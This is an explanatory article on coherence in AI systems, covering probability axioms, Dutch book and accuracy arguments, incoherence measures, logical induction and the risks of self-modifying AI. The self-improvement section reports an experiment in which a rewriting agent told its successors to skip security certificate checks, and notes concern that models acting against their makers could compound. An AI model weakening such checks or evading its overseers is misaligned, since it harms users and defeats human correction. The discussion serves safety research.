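# Coherence in AI Systems: Probability Axioms, Informal Consistency and Safe Self-Improvement

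## What does it mean to call an AI system coherent?

An AI system is coherent when its beliefs, preferences or answers are consistent with one another. People who work on forecasting, decision theory and AI safety use the word in several different senses, some mathematically exact and some loose.

An example shows the differences. A family asks an AI assistant to help plan a party for tomorrow. One family member asks for the chance of rain, and the assistant answers 60%. In a new conversation, another asks for the chance that it stays dry, and the assistant again answers 60%. They then ask whether to hold the party in the garden or the village hall, and the assistant recommends the hall. When they rephrase the question, it recommends the garden.

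### Four senses of the word

A system is logically consistent if all the statements it accepts outright could be true at once. A system that accepts both "It will rain tomorrow" and "It will stay dry tomorrow" is inconsistent. The assistant has not quite done this, because it gave only percentages. Finding a contradiction requires a further rule for turning percentages into beliefs, such as that the assistant believes whatever it rates above 50%. By that rule, it believes both statements.

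Probabilistic coherence applies to the percentages themselves. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1, so the assistant's credence in rain is 0.6. The statement usually describes an event, which in probability theory means anything that either happens or does not. A set of credences is probabilistically coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes, but the assistant's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2, so no distribution could produce them. In principle, a bettor could exploit this by offering the assistant a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by the assistant's own credences but together lose it money whatever the weather.

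Language models, the text-generating systems behind most AI assistants, make this kind of mistake on a smaller scale. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall within various ranges. In one of the worse cases, a model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A user who asked just one of these questions would have no reason to suspect an error.

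A system can have probabilistically coherent credences and still hold logically inconsistent beliefs. For each number on a fair die, for example, a system might have a credence of 5/6 that the next roll will not land on that number. These credences are coherent. But if the system also believes outright anything it rates above 80%, it believes all six statements, which cannot all be true because the die has to land on one of the numbers.

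Preference coherence concerns choices. An agent (anything that chooses between actions) prefers the hall to the garden if it would pick the hall when it could have either. Its preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An agent with circular preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

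Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent favours an outcome. The scale is arbitrary in the way that a temperature scale is: the order of the numbers matters, and so do the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not where zero lies. Suppose the assistant gives 100 to a dry party in the garden, 10 to a wet one, and 60 to a party in the hall in any weather. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence in that outcome. If the assistant starts from its answer about rain, its credence in dry weather should be 0.4, and the garden comes to

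0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46.

The hall, at 60, is better. If the assistant starts instead from its answer about dry weather, its credence in rain should be 0.4, and the garden comes to

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64.

Now the garden is better. The assistant's preferences about parties are the same in both calculations, but its credences are inconsistent, so its choice depends on which credence it uses. Using both at once does not help, because the weights then add up to 1.2 and the result, 66, is not a weighted average.

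Finding utilities that match a list of choices is a fairly weak test of coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) follow philosophers who consider such utilities easy to find, and examine whether preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. If it prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but picks B over the improved A, its preferences form a cycle. A test that never presented the improved A would miss this cycle.

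Informal consistency is a looser requirement that includes giving the same answer to a reworded question and holding the same values from one conversation to the next. The assistant's switch from hall to garden is a failure of this kind. Whether it also breaks an axiom depends on how one counts the options. If both wordings describe the same two plans, the assistant prefers each plan to the other, and no set of utilities can represent that. If "moving the party indoors" and "giving up the garden" count as different options, the assistant has broken no axiom. The axioms do not determine whether two descriptions refer to the same option, so a person has to judge. An assistant can also be informally consistent and still break the axioms. If it answered 60% for rain and 60% for dry weather however the family worded the question, its answers would be consistent but formally incoherent, because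 the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

### Coherence, accuracy and belief

A coherent system can be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Its credences fit a probability distribution that assigns all probability to one absurd outcome, and no bettor can build a Dutch book against them. A system that is certain of a false story about the world is also coherent if it is equally certain of everything that follows from the story.

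Incoherent credences can also be nearly right. Suppose that rain falls on 60% of days like tomorrow. A system that gives 0.60 to rain and 0.42 to dry weather is slightly incoherent but almost exactly correct, whereas a coherent system that gives 0.05 and 0.95 is useless for planning.

In practice, coherence and accuracy seem to go together. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by coherence and by accuracy, measuring accuracy by the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. The study covered only these fifteen models and one kind of question, forecasts of stock returns, and it does not show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. A common cause, such as more careful reasoning, could produce both.

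Measuring coherence is useful because researchers can do it before the outcome is known. Checking the accuracy of a rain forecast means waiting for the weather, but probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain are already wrong because they add up to more than 1. The test needs only the answers and the logical relations between the questions. However, it can only find incoherence in the questions asked. Adding questions can expose more incoherence but can't undo any already found, so passing a short test is weak evidence that a system is coherent.

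For preferences, the counterpart of accuracy is having acceptable values. Ajayi and colleagues treat reasonable values and coherent values as separate conditions for trusting another agent. Values are reasonable if they fall within the range that a society of people with differing views can accept. An agent that always and predictably preferred cruelty would still be coherent.

Tests also measure a system's outputs, which may not express anything it believes. Andrews and Sarkar state that their measure describes a model's responses, which may or may not match "true" beliefs. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a model with a settled internal estimate could still report it differently on different occasions. Conversely, a ten-line program that reports one minus the chance of rain whenever someone asks about dry weather will always pass the party test without having any opinion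 about the weather. The dispute over values is wider. Ajayi and colleagues describe one camp that sees language models as text generators with no stable identity, a blend of countless possible characters, and another that attributes to them real values that emerge as models grow.

Researchers can study coherence without settling that dispute. When a model runs commands or edits files, contradictory outputs cause trouble whether or not the model holds contradictory beliefs. The dispute matters more for predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Its consistent answers are likely to persist there if they rest on something stable inside the model, but they may not if they rest on a habit it learned for a familiar type of question.

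### Systems that change themselves

A system that modifies itself creates one of the least familiar situations it can face. Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, weights, instructions or goals, or builds a successor to replace itself. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The successor is the system that results, however small the change. For example, if an assistant edits its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation, its weights stay the same, but the assistant that uses the edited prompt is a successor. At the other extreme, a model designs and trains the next model. Self-improvement is self-modification or self-training intended to make the system better at something, whether or not it succeeds.

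Changes also differ in how far their effects reach. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software-writing agent that keeps submitting untested work. In the simplest variant, the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting, tries the new prompt on held-out tasks, and keeps it if the results are good. In another variant, it changes the rule for selecting its own training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction, which affects what all later versions learn. In the most far-reaching variant, it changes its procedure for revising such rules. It used to adjust the rule directly from a count of failures, and now it searches among several candidate rules and runs trials of each. A reminder that lasts for a single submission does not count as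 one of these changes because it does not persist.

The survey uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that revise their own mechanism of revision and then reuse it, even if humans approve each step. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. A fairly modest agent could meet the survey's definition, but no system yet meets Anthropic's.

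A successor can inherit mistakes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. The researchers planted tasks that involved self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects as unverified. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

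AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public measures of how much of this work AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026). "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping to build the next* (2026). None of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month, and an automatic screen blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their actions.

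Other evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In November the independent evaluator METR published a study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes it as finding that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic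 redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Anthropic's essay raises the concern that the rare cases in which today's models act against their makers' intentions could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Incoherence might compound in a similar way. Suppose the family lets the party assistant edit its own system prompt, and it considers adding the line "always recommend the hall". The edit looks like an improvement if the assistant reasons from its answer about rain (60 against 46), but harmful if it reasons from its answer about dry weather (60 against 64). If the line is added, the successor will recommend the hall whatever the weather, and nothing in the prompt will show that the line is there because of an accident of wording.

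That is a reason to put coherence first, and Ajayi and colleagues make a similar point when they say that coherent values are probably necessary for trusting autonomous agents outside the conditions of their training. But a perfectly coherent assistant that was certain it never rains would delete every mention of the hall, however the family asked. So it is not obvious that coherence protects anyone, or that more of it is always better. Does a system need to be coherent before it can safely change itself? A safe change must do more than raise a test score. The successor should still respect the limits that people set for the original, and people should still be able to inspect the change and undo it.

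## What do the probability axioms require of a system's beliefs?

The assistant's two answers about the weather, 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, break the axioms of probability, a short set of rules that every probability distribution satisfies. For a finite set of events there are three axioms, where P(A) stands for the credence in event A:

1. Non-negativity: P(A) is never below 0.
2. Normalization: if A is certain to happen, P(A) = 1.
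3. Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The other familiar rules follow from these. Rain and no rain cannot both happen, and one of them must, so their credences have to add up to 1:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

When one event contains another, the smaller event cannot have the higher credence. Rain is either heavy or light, so P(rain) = P(heavy rain) + P(light rain), and since P(light rain) is at least 0, P(heavy rain) cannot exceed P(rain). For events that can happen together, such as rain and wind, adding the two credences counts the wet and windy days twice, so one has to subtract them once:

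P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If the assistant assigns a credence of 0.6 to rain and 0.7 to wind, its credence that both will occur must be at least 0.3, because otherwise its credence that at least one will occur would exceed 1.

Checking events two at a time can miss a violation of the axioms. Suppose the first rain of the day could come in the morning, the afternoon or the evening, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.4. Any two add up to an acceptable 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1.

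Normalization requires a system to assign probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Full coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

### The Dutch book theorem

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is about betting. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Take a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. For an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain, 0.60 is a fair price, since its expected gain is

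0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.

The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell any ticket at its fair price. The party assistant will then pay 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket on dry weather. It spends 1.20 and gets back 1.00, because exactly one of the tickets pays out. If its credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both tickets from it for 0.80 and collected 1.00.

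The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how violating each axiom exposes an agent to a similar sure loss. An agent with a negative credence in an event would pay someone to take a ticket on it. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in something certain would sell a ticket on it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. If additivity fails, the agent prices a ticket on "A or B" differently from a ticket on A plus a ticket on B, and the bettor buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other.

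Conversely, no finite set of bets can form a Dutch book against coherent credences, as Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. If one probability distribution produces all the credences, every ticket at its fair price has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any package of tickets. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists.

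In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) combines the two directions to conclude that a model's stated probabilities avoid every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. A model that avoids every Dutch book will therefore also pass any other test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers.

### Do bets reveal beliefs?

The Dutch book theorem does not establish that incoherence will cost anyone money. An incoherent system can refuse to bet, or never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit it. It might even profit from a bettor who takes the wrong side, because reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain.

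Many philosophers therefore treat the loss as a symptom of putting two prices on the same thing, which is inconsistent whether or not anyone trades on it. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered. The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected contain an example. A ticket on the combined range pays exactly what a pair of tickets on the two narrower ranges pays, but the model's probabilities imply a price of 0.8167 for the single ticket and 0.7833 for the pair.

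This reading assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of its parts, which isn't always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because he could lose both and have to walk home. One reply is to measure the bets' value in utility, which already accounts for his need for the bus fare. Another is to consider only agents who value nothing but money, and every dollar equally. Both replies justify the sum by assuming something about what the agent values, so the Dutch book exposes a fault in its beliefs and values taken together. The assumption seems harmless when the stakes are small and the agent has plenty of money.

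The step from a credence to a price is also open to question. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent can have incoherent credences without being committed to bets that lose for certain. The party assistant can illustrate this. The calculation that made 0.60 a fair price for the rain ticket gave dry weather a weight of 0.4, which assumes that the two credences add up to 1. If the assistant uses the credence it actually has in dry weather, its expected gain from buying the ticket is

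0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12,

and it turns the offer down. The most it would pay for either ticket is 0.50, and two tickets at 0.50 cost exactly what they return. The philosopher Pruss discusses a more general method for basing decisions on inconsistent credences, which escapes all Dutch books.

De Finetti avoided the problem by defining a credence as the number an agent would give in a suitable betting game. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure, which leaves open whether thermometers measure anything of interest.

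Hedden's escape doesn't much help a system that reports probabilities to other people. Bettors can't exploit an assistant that says 60% while betting as if it meant 50%, but the family can't know that it makes this conversion. They will use 0.6 when they compare the garden with the hall, and the result will depend on which question they happened to ask.

### The accuracy argument

A second argument leaves bets out and considers only how close credences come to the truth. Score each credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the event happens, or from 0 if it does not, and add up the scores. A lower total is better. If it rains, the assistant's total is

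(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. If the assistant had given 0.5 to each, its total would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So it can tell, without checking the weather, that another pair of credences is more accurate than its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the same numbers.

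The reason is visible in a diagram with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in dry weather on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), the truth if it rains, to (0, 1), the truth if it stays dry. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the credences closer to both ends. De Finetti proved the same result for any finite number of events. In Joyce's example, an agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to less than 1. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be more accurate whatever happens.

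For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed improvement is half the square of the difference between the sum of the credences and 1. For the party assistant, that is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. For the nearly right forecast of 0.60 and 0.42 discussed earlier, it is 0.0002. A slight incoherence therefore guarantees only a tiny loss of accuracy. The argument also doesn't favour every coherent alternative, such as the useless forecast of 0.05 and 0.95.

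De Finetti treated the squared error as a fine that a player who cares about money would want to keep low. Joyce made accuracy itself the goal, and argued that the result holds for every reasonable way of measuring it. The current version requires the score to be continuous and strictly proper, which means that an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to score better than any others. Given such a score, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible outcome, and no set scores better than a coherent one in every possible outcome.

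The accuracy argument depends on that condition. If the score adds up plain distances instead of their squares, the assistant scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. The usual objection to plain distance is that it rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who thinks rain 60% likely would expect the best score from reporting 100%. But that objection relies on what a coherent forecaster would expect, and someone who doubts the axioms need not accept coherent expectations as the standard. Pruss develops this complaint, which he credits to Norton, and concludes that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for the axioms, but not very much.

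The argument also assumes that credences do not affect the events they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on accuracy describes a mind reader who controls whether a statement is true. If an agent gives exactly 0.8 to the statement and 0.1 to its negation, the mind reader makes the statement true. If the agent has any other credences, he does whatever makes them inaccurate, so the incoherent pair is more accurate than any coherent one. Milder cases occur in ordinary life, as when a forecast that a bank will fail frightens its customers into withdrawing their money.

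### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox took a third route, which involves neither bets nor scores. He asked what a numerical system for reasoning about plausibility must look like if it is to extend ordinary logic. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, lists what the theorem needs:

- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
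- Plausibilities respect logic, so that equivalent statements have the same plausibility.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and does not rise when that rises.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and that of A given B. The dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- The system can handle three statements with almost any combination of plausibilities.

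Any system that meets these conditions follows probability theory, though possibly on a different scale. For example, a system that reported the square of every probability would give 0.36 to rain and 0.16 to dry weather, and taking square roots would recover 0.6 and 0.4. Similarly, if the assistant always gave 0.6 to statements as likely as their opposites, and adjusted all its other numbers to match, its 0.6 would mean one half. Cox's theorem therefore rules out only sets of numbers that no rescaling can turn into probabilities. Reading the assistant's 60% as an ordinary percentage takes a further assumption, although a natural one for a system that talks to people.

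Critics have attacked the first and last conditions. Some rival theories use two numbers for each statement, one for how far the evidence supports it and one for how far it supports the negation, to distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern (1999) objects to the last condition, which no system with a finite set of possibilities can meet in the form he discusses. He had earlier built a finite example that satisfies Cox's more intuitive assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probability theory. Van Horn replies that a logic should work in every domain, and that even a finite set of statements can have infinitely many plausibilities as the information about them varies. In a later paper, *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from four requirements, each of which preserves a property of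 ordinary logic.

### How incoherent is a set of credences?

The Dutch book theorem sorts sets of credences into coherent and incoherent. For comparing systems, a number is more useful, and Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the system's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets that the bettor buys on that event, with a negative number if the bettor sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. The incoherence of the whole set is

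ℓ(p) = max over b of ( min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any package of bets can achieve. The condition on the right caps the total stake, because otherwise a bettor could multiply any sure profit by betting more. Since the profit is a sum of stakes multiplied by fixed numbers, a computer can find the best package by linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form.

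In the party example, the bettor sells the assistant half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on dry weather, for 0.30 each. The bettor pays out 0.50 whatever the weather, and so makes a profit of 0.10.

The stock example involves three events: two neighbouring ranges of returns, and the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range. The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third and owes a third. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the initial difference of 0.0111.

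Andrews and Sarkar also prove that ℓ(p) equals the distance from the system's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single probability. The smallest adjustment that makes the stock forecasts coherent raises the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowers that of the combined range by 0.0111. This gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and the first two add up to the third, apart from rounding.

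To see why the two quantities match, suppose the bettor knew the true probabilities. The best bet would put the whole stake on the event the system had most mispriced, for an expected profit equal to the size of that error. An opponent choosing the true probabilities to minimize this profit would pick the coherent set whose largest gap from the system's numbers was smallest. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that the bettor can secure the same profit without knowing the true probabilities, by spreading the stake over several events.

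Incoherence scores are easiest to compare between systems that answered the same questions. If a system gives 0.12 to each of ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, its probabilities add up to 1.2, just as the party assistant's do. But its incoherence is only 0.02, because each of the ten numbers needs only a small correction. The score also doesn't identify which answer was wrong. The nearest coherent set to the assistant's credences is 0.5 and 0.5, even if the true chance of rain is 0.6 and the only mistake was about dry weather.

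### Changing credences in response to evidence

The axioms apply to credences held at one time. A system that learns something needs a further rule, and the standard one is conditionalization: after learning E and nothing more, the new credence in A should equal the old conditional credence,

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Suppose the evening before the party, the assistant has coherent credences about clouds at breakfast and rain later. It gives 0.45 to clouds and rain, 0.05 to clouds and no rain, 0.15 to a clear sky and rain, and 0.35 to a clear sky and no rain, so its credence in rain is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. If it sees clouds at breakfast, it should raise its credence in rain to 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

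There is a Dutch book argument for this rule too, which the philosopher David Lewis devised. Suppose the assistant plans to raise its credence only to 0.7 if it sees clouds. That evening a bettor sells it three tickets, all at fair prices:

| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays 1 if there are clouds and then rain | 0.45 |
| Pays 0.90 if the sky is clear at breakfast | 0.45 |
| Pays 0.20 if there are clouds at breakfast | 0.10 |

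The assistant has paid 1.00. If the sky is clear, it collects 0.90 and loses 0.10. If there are clouds, it collects 0.20, and the bettor buys back the ticket on clouds and rain at the assistant's new price of 0.70. The assistant then has 0.90 in total and again loses 0.10, whether or not it rains.

This argument is weaker than the one for the axioms because the bettor has to know in the evening how the assistant will respond in the morning. If the assistant were going to overreact and move to 0.95, the bettor would need to take the other side of every bet. If an agent has no fixed plan and ends up with a different credence, the bettor cannot know in advance which side to take. At most, then, the argument shows that an agent should not plan to break the rule. It also requires that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books reports a proof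 by Dmitri Gallow that where they do overlap, a bettor can exploit even an agent that conditionalizes.

Hedden objects to all arguments of this kind. In his view an agent can only decide what to do now, so a series of acts spread over time is neither rational nor irrational. Even those who disagree have to explain why similar reasoning leads to absurd results elsewhere. For example, a bettor can also exploit an agent that does not trust its own future credences. But if someone has just taken a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly, he would be foolish to adopt that belief now, even though refusing to do so exposes him to a Dutch book.

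Accuracy provides better support for conditionalization. In the evening, the assistant's credence in rain given clouds at breakfast is 0.9. If it plans to move to 0.9 when it sees clouds, its expected squared error in that case is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If it plans to move to 0.7, its expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, for any strictly proper score, an agent that knows which distinct pieces of evidence it might receive expects the best accuracy from planning to conditionalize. Their proof concerns which plan looks best beforehand, judged by the agent's starting credences, which may fit the world badly.

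## Can a system with limited computing power be coherent?

Full coherence requires logical omniscience, which no person or computer can achieve. Theorems of arithmetic follow from its axioms by logic alone, so a coherent system that is sure of the axioms must be equally sure of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a recent example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. Until then, a mathematician who thought the hypothesis 95% likely was reasonable but incoherent, because it followed from axioms she already accepted. Someone who had always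 been certain of it for no good reason was coherent on this point.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a smaller example. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, because the first statement cannot be true while the second is false. A statement is never less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent system must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the system must assign a credence of 0 to the claim that it is. A sensible credence for anyone who has not calculated the digit is about 0.1, which is incoherent in both cases.

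A bettor who has calculated the digit can make a certain profit from a system that prices the ticket at 0.10, by buying if the digit is a 7 and selling if it is not. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that the bettor needs to know only one logical fact that the system does not. Such a loss shows only that the bettor has done more arithmetic, not that the system has put two prices on what it could recognize as the same thing.

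Logicians who model knowledge face the same difficulty, because in their standard models an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, examine four ways around it. In one, the agent treats some impossible situations as possible. If the digit is a 7 in some situations and a 3 in others, the agent can have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7.

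### The cost of checking

A linear program can test whether the probabilities assigned to a finite set of events are coherent. Andrews notes that the test's running time grows only polynomially with the number of events and the number of possible outcomes, but there are often too many outcomes for the test to be practical. Ten cut-off points divide a stock's possible returns into just 11 ranges, but 30 unrelated yes-or-no statements have more than a billion combinations of answers, and 100 have about 10³⁰.

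A cleverer method can sometimes avoid listing every combination of truth values, but no known method is fast in every case. Suppose a system gives a credence of 1 to a long statement built from many simple ones with "and", "or" and "not". That credence is coherent if and only if some combination of truth values makes the statement true. Finding out whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Confirming coherence is easier when the system also supplies a list of outcomes and their probabilities. If credences in k statements are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 outcomes produces them, so a short list is enough to prove coherence.

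No algorithm can always tell whether a system's credences about arithmetic are coherent. Suppose a system is certain of the usual axioms and has a credence of 0.5 in some statement about whole numbers. This is coherent only if the axioms neither prove nor refute the statement. A program can search through all possible proofs one by one, and if it finds a proof or a refutation, it has shown that the system is incoherent. If neither exists, the search never ends, and no general method can confirm that the credence is coherent, because no algorithm can tell for every statement whether it has a proof.

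### When a lemma helps

Limited computing power can also make a system's answers depend on the order of the questions. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes a system that gives a theorem a higher probability when it is also asked about a lemma. A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove the theorem.

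For example, someone asks a system how likely it is that 8,051 is not prime. The system only has time to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides it evenly. About half of the numbers of this size that aren't divisible by any of these are prime, so the system answers 0.50. The person then asks how likely it is that 8,051 is not prime and that 8,051 = 90² − 7². The system checks that 8,100 − 49 = 8,051, factors the difference of two squares into 83 × 97, and answers 0.99. The two answers are incoherent because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

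Arbital points out that this is not a full-blown fallacy, because the system never assigns the conjunction a higher probability than the theorem at any single moment. If someone asked about the theorem again, the system would now answer at least 0.99. If the system had looked out of the window between the two questions and seen rain, nobody would object to a change in its credence about rain. Here it has only done more thinking, without observing anything new.

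Mechanically enforcing the conjunction rule would make matters worse. A system that remembered its first answer and capped the second at 0.50 would satisfy the rule but ignore a proof. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that such rules should apply to a reasoner only once it has proved the logical relation in question. This excuses a reasoner that does not yet know the relation, but it does not specify what the reasoner's credences should be before it finds the proof.

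### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose keeping the idea behind the Dutch book but considering only bettors with limited computing power.

The reasoner publishes a list of prices each day for tickets on statements. As in the Dutch book argument, the price of a ticket is the reasoner's credence in the statement. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

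A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ steps, which is the usual definition of efficient computation. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, some statements would have no stable price. One example is "The price of this statement today is below 0.50". At any price below 0.50 it is true and traders would buy, while at 0.50 or more it is false and they would sell. A trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51, with orders that vary continuously, must do neither at some price in between.

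Tickets on unproved statements have no settled value, so the definition covers every plausible world. A world is an assignment of true or false to each statement. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything proved by then and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are in fact impossible, and the prover rules them out only gradually.

Let Vₙ(W) be a trader's net worth on day n if W is the true world. The trader exploits the market if Vₙ(W) is bounded below but not above across all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner that satisfies this criterion is called a logical inductor.

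Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked no more than 50, and every later purchase earns a guaranteed 0.50. A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved. If it buys ten tickets on one statement at 0.20 and ten on another at 0.30, it spends 5. Once the prover shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. A single Dutch book does not violate the criterion, so the party assistant's loss of 0.20 on a pair of tickets would violate it only if a trader could repeat the trade forever.

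### How the algorithm works

The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which that strategy cannot profit. Consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + tickets bought)),

where a sale counts as a negative purchase. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is some set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader does nothing, buys at 1 or sells at 0, and none of these can make money. If a trader buys 0.8 − p tickets at price p, for example, the fixed point is 0.8. MarketMaker searches by brute force for fractions close enough to a fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. Over all days the gains come to no more than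 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a set budget in any plausible world.

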